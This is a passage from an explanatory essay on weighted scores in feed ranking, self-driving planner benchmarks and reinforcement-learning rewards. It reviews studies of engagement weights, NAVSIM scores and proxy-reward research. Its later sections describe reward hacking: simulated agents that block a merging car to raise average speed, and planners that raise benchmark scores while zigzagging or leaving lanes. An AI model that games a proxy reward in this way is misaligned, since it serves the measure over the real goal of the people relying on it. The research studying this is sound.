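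This testimony comes from interested parties. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has a motive to blame an algorithm. One outside figure is a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence, and those clashes alone could have caused the rise. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the Polish team was admitting to something unflattering.

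Facebook's public replies mostly did not address the weights. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that a dedicated team worked to limit this. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of cherry-picking quotations, and denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. Clegg also argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, which is true in general, but the angry reaction is a poor example.

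### A model for choosing weights

Platform staff usually choose weights by running experiments, surveying users and using their judgment. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, asked what the weights ought to be. Their model has one user and two producers, each offering one item. The platform predicts several behaviors for each item, such as clicks and likes, and ranks the items by a weighted sum. They write each prediction as

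prediction = true value + bias + noise + effort.

True value is how much the user would value the item on reflection. Bias is the user's tendency to engage with it for other reasons, as when people click on gossip they don't care about. Noise is the model's prediction error from limited data. Effort is whatever the producer does to attract engagement without improving the item, such as writing a misleading headline.

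Each behavior then has three properties:

- Value-faithfulness (VF) is how much higher the prediction is, on average, for the better item than for the worse one when neither producer makes any effort. A like usually has more of it than a click, because people click on bad items too.
- Noisiness is the variance of the prediction error. The model assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent.
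- Strategy-robustness is how expensive the behavior is for producers to manipulate. The cost grows with the square of the effort, so twice the effort costs four times as much.

If users perform a behavior more often on the worse item, the behavior has negative value-faithfulness, and Milli and colleagues would reward its absence. The angry reaction probably had negative value-faithfulness, at least on news and politics. If so, its weight should have been negative, and Facebook's cuts from 5 to 4 to 1.5 reduced the error but left the weight positive.

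### The best weights without gaming

Suppose first that producers make no effort. The platform wants the better item to rank first as often as possible. On average, the better item's score is higher by the sum of each behavior's weight times that behavior's value-faithfulness. Prediction errors sometimes put the worse item first, so the best weights make this average lead as large as possible relative to the typical error.

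Raising the weight on a behavior increases the lead at a constant rate, equal to the behavior's value-faithfulness. It also increases the variance of the total error, at a rate proportional to the behavior's variance times its current weight, so the first bit of weight adds almost no variance and each further bit adds more. Moving weight from one behavior to another helps if the second offers more lead per unit of added variance. This stops helping when the ratio is the same for every behavior, which happens when each weight is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by variance. In matrix notation, the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹VF, where Σ holds the variances.

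Suppose a user is 3 percentage points more likely to like the better of two items than the worse one, and the prediction of a like has a standard error of 3 points. For clicks, both figures are 1 point. The variances are 9 and 1, so the best weights are 3/9 for likes and 1/1 for clicks, a ratio of 1 to 3.

| Weights (like, click) | Average lead | Standard error of lead | Better item comes first |
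|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 3 | 4.2 | 76% |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 76% |
| 3, 1 (by value-faithfulness alone) | 10 | 12.8 | 78% |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 81% |
| 1, 3 (best) | 6 | 6.0 | 84% |

A like should get a third of the weight of a click, even though it is three times as faithful. Weighting by faithfulness alone, which most people would probably try first, does worse here than equal weights. But the differences are modest, as Dawes would have expected.

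The formula also partly supports X's practice of giving rare reactions large weights. If all the numbers for a reaction are a tenth as big, its value-faithfulness falls to a tenth and its variance to a hundredth, so its weight should be ten times as large. But the model also has less data to learn from when a reaction is rare, and the extra error reduces the weight that reaction should get.

### When both producers game the score

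Now let the producers make an effort. Each one will push a behavior up until a little more effort costs as much as it gains in the chance of ranking first. The gain depends on the weight on that behavior and on how likely the two totals are to be nearly tied. Both producers are in the same contest and face the same costs, so both settle on the same effort:

effort on a behavior = chance of a near tie × weight ÷ strategy-robustness.

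When producers put equal effort into manipulating the ranking, the effects cancel out. In the example, suppose both producers write clickbait headlines that add 2 points to predicted clicks. Both totals rise by 6, the better item's average lead is still 6, and it still comes first 84% of the time. The user loses nothing, and neither producer gains a place from the effort. In this model, then, the best weights for users don't depend on strategy-robustness. Producers would prefer more weight on behaviors that are hard to manipulate, because that would spare them the effort.

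The Facebook evidence doesn't fit this result well. The model holds each item's true value fixed, whereas the Polish party said it had changed its posts. Suppose two posts are worth 8 and 5 to a reader, and both writers make them angrier, which lowers the values to 5 and 2. The better post still comes first 84% of the time. The model measures the user's welfare by that percentage alone, so it shows no loss, although the better post is now worth 5 instead of 8. Milli and colleagues note that their result would not hold if effort improved the items, and it fails for the same reason if effort makes them worse.

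It is also a strong assumption that producers are equally willing to write clickbait. If only the worse producer writes a clickbait headline, the lead in the example disappears and either producer is equally likely to rank first. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes honest publishers, who pick their most clickable headlines from those that are true, and dishonest ones, who pick from all possible headlines. The most clickable headlines are therefore disproportionately false. The Spanish parties that said they tried to avoid attacks presumably had rivals who didn't try. So a platform that cares about its users has good reason to give less weight to behaviors that are easy to provoke, whatever the equilibrium implies.

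### Testing the weights on 70 million links

Milli and colleagues also tried their formula on real data. Facebook and the academic organization Social Science One had released reaction counts for about 70 million web links shared on the site. The researchers compared three sets of weights for the six reactions: Facebook's (1 for a like and 5 for everything else), weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and their own, which also accounted for noise. For each month of 2017, they ranked the links with at least 100,000 views, using weights estimated from the month before.

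To measure value, they assumed that a "love" reaction was worth 1 and that any other reaction was worth its correlation with love. By that measure, their weights produced more value than either alternative. The comparison with weights based on faithfulness alone is more telling, because those weights come from the same correlations that define value and would have produced the most value if the predictions had no noise.

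With their weights, the top links also included less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and more links from sites that experts rate highly, although neither measure was part of the formula. Among reactions, love and "wow" got the most weight, which is odd because Facebook's own staff had found "wow" more common on toxic posts and misinformation. The improvement presumably came from putting less weight on some of the other reactions.

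This was a re-ranking of old data, so no user saw the resulting feed, and publishers had no chance to respond to it, for instance by producing more posts that get people to click the heart.

### Does engagement ranking give people what they want?

The best argument for ranking by engagement is that people use a platform more when their feeds are ranked this way. In platform experiments that Cunningham reviews, users with engagement-ranked feeds typically had 1% to 9% higher daily use than users with unranked feeds, and spent 10% to 99% more time on the platform. When Facebook's parent company gave some users a chronological feed for three months in 2020, their time on Facebook fell by 20% and their time on Instagram by 10%.

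An independent experiment also found that the ranked feed was more engaging. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on wellbeing. It also moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on their views. One likely reason is that they still followed accounts they had added while using the ranked feed.

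If people use a feed more without feeling better for it, it makes sense to ask them what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They mixed the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person with the ten latest from accounts the person followed (the chronological feed), and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one. People slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets to the ranked feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked feed's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

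Replies may explain part of this. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the press reports about ragebait on X, compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, while the values the algorithm promoted correlated with theirs at −0.15. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies were close to unrelated to their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). In the weights model, this means a reply has low value-faithfulness, yet X's August formula gives it ten times the weight of a like. The evidence on replies is thin, because the analysis covered 961 reactions from 149 people and fewer than 7%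 of those reactions were replies, which implies about 65 replies.

Feeds built from what people say they want differ greatly from the feeds they get. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between the order of posts in the engagement feed and their order when ranked by values users had chosen. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, feeds based on stated preferences differed from the engagement feed more than a random feed did. This suggests that engagement ranking tended to push down the stories participants said they wanted.

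But stated preferences are also an imperfect proxy. When Milli, Carroll and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by the person's own answers, anger and partisanship fell. Partisanship fell almost entirely because people were shown fewer tweets by the other side, and hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents. The study of young adults found no such narrowing.

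How people are asked for their preferences also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their preferences, and 29% preferred the baseline. When participants set out their preferences through a structured manual process instead, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline, a difference too small to show a preference.

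Whether a platform can listen to its users without losing retention depends on what it would have to remove. Cunningham reports that clickbait, scams and other low-quality content attract engagement but drive people away in the long run, so demoting them often increases retention. YouTube, for instance, switched from maximizing clicks to maximizing viewing time in 2012, and lost clicks at first but gained retention. Abuse and extreme partisanship are harder to remove because they often bring people back. Platforms that asked users about such content were often disappointed to find that users liked it fairly well.

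The largest test of alternative rankings so far had mixed results. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Their five algorithms promoted material such as posts that both parties would find valuable, or added news from credible sources. Compared with the platforms' own ranking, the algorithms reduced hostility between parties slightly, by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, so the subtitle's description of less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement" was true only on X. People also reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

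A less drastic option is to keep the weighted sum and add a term for what users say. Many platforms already predict how a person would answer a question such as "How interested are you in this post?" and include the prediction in the ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) came out of a workshop of 18 experts, including people from seven major platforms. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues, the experts agreed that these predictions can improve retention. Engagement still dominates the scores, partly because few users answer surveys, which makes the predictions noisy. Under the Σ⁻¹VF formula, a faithful but noisy signal should get a small weight, but a platform could justify a larger one by surveying more people.

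## Driving planners that score possible paths

Some self-driving systems choose a path much as a social media feed chooses a post. The planner, which decides where the car goes next, generates many candidate paths, predicts how each would score on criteria such as safety and progress, and picks the one with the highest total. Dozens of research groups now use a formula that differs from X's and Facebook's because it includes gates that can reduce the whole total to zero. A path that hits a pedestrian therefore scores zero, regardless of its other scores.

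*CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical planner of this kind. It takes images from four cameras and proposes 64 paths, each a list of eight positions and headings covering the next four seconds. A second neural network, the scorer, then predicts each path's criterion scores. It has to predict them because the true scores depend on where other road users will go. In training, developers can compute the true scores from recorded drives, which show what happened next.

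### The NAVSIM score

The formula comes from a benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced. A planner receives the sensor data from one moment in a recorded drive and commits to a path for the next four seconds. Software simulates the car following that path while everyone else moves exactly as in the recording, even if the car gets in their way. The path's score, called the PDM Score or PDMS, is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

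| Term | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Whether the car causes a collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a static object, 1 for neither |
| DAC, drivable-area compliance | Whether the car stays on the road | 0 or 1 |
| EP, ego progress ("ego" is the planner's own car) | Distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
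| TTC, time to collision | Whether the car always keeps a safe margin, assuming it held its speed and heading | 0 or 1 |
| C, comfort | Whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits | 0 or 1 |

Suppose a car is coming up behind slower traffic. Path A keeps the car at its current speed and makes full progress, but gets too close to the car ahead and fails the time-to-collision check. It scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 7/12, or 0.58. Path B slows down, makes 60% of the possible progress and passes the check, so it scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12 = 10/12, or 0.83. The planner chooses B. It would choose B for any amount of progress above zero, because a path loses as many points for failing the check as for standing still.

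Path C swerves around the slower car. It earns full marks for progress, time to collision and comfort, but two of its wheels leave the road. The part in brackets comes to 12/12, but the gate multiplies it by zero, so C scores below both A and B.

PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model, an older rule-based planner. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), this planner chose the path with the highest PDM score, and NAVSIM adopted the scoring function as its benchmark. NAVSIM also took the weights of 5, 5 and 2 from this planner and from a 2023 competition. Making the weights equal would not change the ranks of the top three entries in NAVSIM's 2024 challenge, as we would expect from Dawes's work on crude sums.

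### Why collisions and road limits multiply

If the two gates were ordinary terms, a planner could make up for leaving the road by scoring well on other terms. If NC and DAC each had a weight of 5 in a sum divided by 22, Path C would score 17/22, or 0.77. A path that stayed on the road with 60% progress but failed the time-to-collision check would score only 15/22, or 0.68. Under the actual formula, the second path scores 0.42 and C scores 0.

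A very large weight on staying on the road would also put C last, but C would still get points for its progress. Multiplication removes those points, which is why AI developers also use gates to keep language models from earning points for short answers that are wrong. However, a gate can't rank failures. If every candidate hits another road user, they all score 0, and the formula can't distinguish the gentlest collision from the rest.

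The second version of the score has more gates. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe this extended score, EPDMS, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes out as

The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) multiplies four scores by a weighted average of five others. The four multipliers are no at-fault collisions (NC), drivable area compliance (DAC), driving direction compliance (DDC) and traffic light compliance (TL), and a zero on any of them makes the total zero. The weighted average covers ego progress (EP) and time to collision (TTC), each with weight 5, and lane keeping (LK), comfort (C) and extended comfort (EC), each with weight 2. The full formula is EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 C + 2 EC) / 16.

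DDC checks that the car drives in the legal direction, and TL that it obeys traffic lights. LK, for lane keeping, penalizes staying too far from the center of the lane for too long. EC, for extended comfort, compares successive plans and penalizes a planner whose plans keep changing. The new version also ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene, since the driver may have had a good reason, such as needing to cross into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

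Cao and colleagues also added a second stage. After the first four seconds, the planner drives again from artificial camera views of nearby positions where the car might have ended up. Other vehicles now react to it. The benchmark gives more weight to views near the point the car actually reached and multiplies the results of the two stages. Across 83 planners, these two-stage scores explained 80% of the variation in results from a full interactive simulation, compared with 70% for a single stage.

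### The crash rate a reward accepts

Earlier work on training cars by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, mostly used a weighted sum as the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and examined ten rewards closely. Eight of the ten came with an explanation of how they were designed, and in all eight cases the researchers had written a linear reward and adjusted its weights or terms until the policy drove acceptably.

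Knox and colleagues were able to run two tests on nine of the reward functions. The first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total.

The second test finds the crash rate at which driving is worth no more than staying parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

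reward(parked) = p × reward(arrives) + (1 − p) × reward(crashes).

Suppose arriving is worth 100, staying parked 0 and crashing −400. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when p, the probability of arriving, is 0.8, so driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car completes more than four trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 45 km. Lowering that rate to one crash per million kilometers would require a penalty of about ten million.

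Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk drivers' crash rate only roughly, by multiplying the rate for all drivers that age by 37. One of the nine rewards was also for a racing video game. Neither caveat matters much with a gap this large.

Designers may keep crash penalties mild because a policy that has barely learned to drive will crash often, and if the penalty is too large it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually to its proper value during training.

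PDMS passes the first test, because a crash with another road user scores 0 and a car that stays parked when it could have moved scores 7/12. It does poorly on the second. A crash always sets the score to 0 for a single path with a known outcome, but in an average over many scenes, each crash loses only one scene's points. A planner that crashes in 12% of scenes and drives perfectly in the rest averages 0.88, while one that never crashes but makes 70% progress averages 0.875.

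The same trade can happen within a single choice, because a planner on the road has only predictions to score. A path with a predicted 0.93 for staying on the road and full marks on everything else totals 0.93. That beats the 0.92 total of a path that is certain to stay on the road but makes only 80% progress. If the prediction is well calibrated, choosing the first path means taking a 7% chance of leaving the road in exchange for faster progress.

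### From copying drivers to maximizing the score

Until recently, most planners that worked directly from camera images learned by copying recorded human drivers, and researchers judged them by how far their paths strayed from the human's. This measure scores a small deviation that ends in a collision better than a safe path on the other side of an obstacle. On nuScenes, an older dataset, a network given only data on the car's own motion matched the best planners on this measure.

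The main argument for composite scores like PDMS is that they measure safety directly. On NAVSIM, a similarly blind network scored 65.6 out of 100, while planners with cameras or other sensors scored about 84.

Developers then began to build the score into planners. The winner of NAVSIM's 2024 challenge, which scored 91.3, predicted the criterion scores of sampled paths and combined them with a score for resembling human driving. Since then, some developers have fine-tuned planners by reinforcement learning with PDMS as the reward, and others have made planners search for high-scoring paths while driving.

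In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) create thousands of variations of each recorded human path, score them in simulation and train a planner on the best ones. With extra training data, the planner scores 95.6, while the human drivers in the recordings score 94.8.

This doesn't make it a better driver. The humans lost points almost entirely on progress, where they averaged 87.5% of the rule-based planner's distance. The version of the planner without extra data averaged 92.9% and scored 95.1 overall, but it left the road in 0.8% of scenes, which the humans never did. So it beat them by trading some safety for speed. (The humans' record is flattering, because NAVSIM removes scenes in which the human scored below 0.8.)

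A planner of this kind also depends on its scorer. Ang and colleagues found that the paths their planner chose had an average true score of 0.945, while the best of each set of 64 candidates averaged 0.994. Generating 96 candidates instead of 64 did not help. When they updated the path generator and the scorer together without safeguards, the planner's PDMS fell below 10 out of 100. They avoided this by repeatedly refitting the scorer to true scores and allowing the generator only small changes.

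### What happened when planners optimized the score

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared published planners before and after optimization to test whether driving improves along with the score. ReCogDrive (in two sizes), Qwen-Drive, DiffusionDrive and NoRD moved from imitation learning to reinforcement learning. GTRS-Dense switched from learning from experts to learning from scores, and TOAD kept its network unchanged but searched for high-scoring paths.

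These are the results on NAVSIM's main test set. Heading jitter, in radians, measures how much a planned path zigzags.

| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
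| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.39 → 0.25 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Every planner's score rose, though TOAD's gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Lane keeping got worse for all except NoRD. The two ReCogDrive planners and DiffusionDrive also drove in the wrong direction more often and planned paths that zigzagged more than twice as much.

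Zhu and colleagues traced these losses to three gaps in the scoring. The simplest is that PDMS ignores driving direction. They built 42 pairs of paths that matched on everything PDMS measures, but one path in each pair was in the wrong lane. The wrong-way paths went an average of 8.8 meters against traffic, yet the mean scores differed by only 0.00002. If direction had been a gate, as in version 2, the wrong-way paths would have scored 0.80 lower.

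Another gap is that comfort is scored pass or fail, so a planner loses no points by driving more roughly within the limits. Plans failed the comfort check in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of DiffusionDrive's 800 candidates tied for the highest PDMS even though some zigzagged far more than others.

The third gap arises because NAVSIM scores the simulated car's movements, and the simulated controller smooths out a rough plan. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive's peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². In one scene, a visibly zigzagging DiffusionDrive plan scored 0.979, while the human driver's path scored 0.878.

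The controller may smooth out the zigzags so that a passenger never feels them. Zhu and colleagues agree that a planner and controller working well together is not a fault in the benchmark, but the gain may then depend on the controller. To test this, they ran five of the planners through 288 scenes, most chosen because another planner had failed there. The planners made a new plan every half second from updated images. In one condition NAVSIM's controller followed each plan, and in the other, called playback, the simulation put the car at the exact positions in the plan.

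| Planner | Change in PDMS with controller | Change in PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Optimization improved three of the five planners when they ran with the controller and made them worse when they ran without it. Under playback, which doesn't use the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 scenes before reinforcement learning and 111 after. With the controller, the number fell from 66 to 27. In an earlier playback run, most of the optimized planner's plans had the car slowing down, but each new plan tended to start at a higher speed than the previous plan had specified. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 meters per second and drove off the road.

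These results show that a gain measured with one controller may not carry over to another, and a developer who saw only the PDMS gains would have no warning of this. They don't show that the optimized planners would drive off real roads. Real cars have controllers, so playback is not the more realistic condition, and the runs lasted only four seconds, with traffic that did not react.

Version 2 of the score detects more of the problem. The two ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive had gained between 0.063 and 0.105 PDMS on the 450 difficult scenes, but none of the three showed a clear gain or loss under the full two-stage test. They left the road less often, which is a real improvement, but their plans became much less consistent from one to the next. In the first stage, the smaller ReCogDrive's extended comfort score fell from 0.764 to 0.329.

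NoRD improved on nearly every measure, including the two-stage score, which rose from 0.178 to 0.257. It started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from finding strange paths that score well, though nobody has tested this.

### Does the score predict driving?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, reached a more favorable result. They collected published scores for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a simulator test in which planners drive 220 short routes among road users that react to them. The planners' rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.90. Among the seven planners they checked for distance from the human path, that distance had no significant correlation with driving results. UniAD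 stayed closest to the human path but had the second-worst driving score.

Among the separate criteria, progress correlated most strongly with driving performance, at 0.83, and collisions most weakly, at 0.45. The eight planners differed little on avoiding collisions, scoring between 97.8 and 99.5, so the low correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less. Wang and colleagues found that NC × DAC × EP ranks the planners as accurately as the full formula, since comfort is close to 100 for all eight and time to collision varies little.

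SafeDrive had the largest difference in rank, coming third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best safety scores of the eight but drove cautiously, and Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. Bench2Drive is itself a composite score, so the difference partly reflects a different choice of how much weight to give caution.

Wang and colleagues compared only eight planners, and they note that a planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points from run to run. But their result is compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues, because the two studies make different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared different planners, whose NAVSIM scores ranged from 83 to 94. Zhu and colleagues compared each planner with an earlier version of itself, and the score often rose by only two to four points. A score can distinguish good planners from poor ones and still be unreliable for judging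 whether a planner drives better after gaining a few points by optimizing that score.

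## Simulated agents given wrong or missing weights

Nobody has an exact formula for good driving, so Zhu and colleagues had to infer what had gotten worse when the planners scored higher. In a simulator, researchers can write both a proxy reward to train the agent on and a "true" reward that they use only to judge it. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt used this design to study what happens as agents get better at optimizing a wrong proxy.

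### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

In one of their tasks, the agent controls a few autonomous cars among many human drivers. In another, it sets the level of lockdown during a simulated epidemic. In a third, it gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Pan and colleagues gave agents proxies with three kinds of error:

- Wrong weight: the proxy has the right criteria in the wrong proportions. A traffic proxy might penalize harsh braking too little.
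- Wrong concept: the proxy measures something else in place of what the designer cares about, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- Too narrow a scope: the proxy measures the right thing in only part of the area or period that matters, such as the traffic near one junction.

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability in four ways: the size of the neural network, how finely the agent could adjust its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) reports that five of the nine proxies Pan and colleagues tried led to reward hacking.

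Sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Agents with small networks let a car on the ramp merge onto the highway. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp, because merging slows the cars already on the highway. Suppose 19 cars are driving at 30 meters per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 25, the average speed is 25. If it never moves, the average is 28.5, but its driver never finishes the commute. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning.

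Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, list the weights for versions of two of these tasks:

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed 1, acceleration 1, gap between cars 0.1 | Commuting time 1, acceleration 1, gap between cars 0.1 |
| Epidemic | Infections 10, lighter restrictions 0.1, smooth changes 0.01 | The same, plus political cost 10 |

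The traffic proxy uses the correct weights but applies them to the wrong measure. The epidemic proxy leaves out political cost, which amounts to giving it a weight of 0 instead of 10.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reran three of the tasks and compared agents trained on the proxy with a base policy that behaves ordinarily, for example by driving as people typically do. The true rewards in these tasks are negative, so a larger magnitude is worse. Training on the proxy made the magnitude 25 times as large as the base policy's in traffic, 8 times in the insulin task and 2.4 times in the epidemic. In the insulin task, they used the patient's health as the true reward and money as the proxy, the reverse of Pan's setup.

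A small error in a proxy objective can keep an agent from ever reaching its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent whose proxy gives a little reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to that goal. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 points, but after reaching it the agent needs 100 steps to get back into position to reach it again. Pursuing the goal then earns about 10 points per step. If the proxy wrongly gives 50 points for each step spent in the intermediate state, a twentieth of what the goal is worth, the agent earns the most by staying there forever.

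### Why an omitted criterion suffers

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain mathematically why leaving out a criterion can do so much damage. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world. Each attribute has a minimum value, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

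Suppose a government values health and public goodwill equally, but its proxy includes only health. The first extra point of health lowers goodwill by half a point, and each further point lowers it by twice as much as the one before.

| Extra health | Goodwill lost | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | −3.5 |
| 5 | 15.5 | −10.5 |
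| 6 | 31.5 | −25.5 |

An agent that maximizes health will keep going past two points, because it can trade a little goodwill for more health as long as goodwill is above its minimum. This argument proves the first theorem, that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

The harm depends on how low the minimum is. If goodwill can fall by only 1.5 points, the government still comes out ahead. If it can fall by 31.5, the government loses 25.5. The second theorem gives the condition under which a low enough minimum for an omitted attribute can make the loss from any incomplete proxy arbitrarily large. The condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level. It typically holds when benefits diminish or costs rise, as in the table.

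Without such a condition, the result can fail. If each additional point of health lowered goodwill by the same half point, every trade would be a net gain. Goodwill would still fall to its minimum, but the government would be better off. The first theorem also assumes that giving up an omitted attribute always frees something the agent can use. If angry citizens ignored the lockdown, driving goodwill to its minimum would harm health too, and the agent would have a reason to stop earlier.

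Both theorems describe the result of unlimited optimization, but real optimizers usually stop well before that point. For example, the NAVSIM score did not include lane keeping, but most of the optimized planners got only slightly worse at it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard because the robot must avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed.

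The second remedy is to keep changing the proxy. In the example, the government could reward health until gaining another point means losing a full point of goodwill, and then stop, or start rewarding goodwill. More generally, the person lists the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. If the robot might destroy a lot of goodwill for a tiny gain in health, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Under some further assumptions, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

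### When can a proxy not be hacked?

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies are completely safe, so that improving the proxy can never make the true reward worse. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the total reward a policy can expect. Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists among the policies under consideration, the two rewards are unhackable.

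In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy score than another and a lower true value.

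This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else. It averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen every day to the attic on random days therefore raises the proxy from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

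The general theorem follows because expected reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. A stochastic policy, which may act at random, can change these frequencies by small amounts in any direction the environment allows. If the proxy and the true reward trade off these frequencies at different rates, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other. So when all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The trivial exception is when either reward has the same expected value for every policy.

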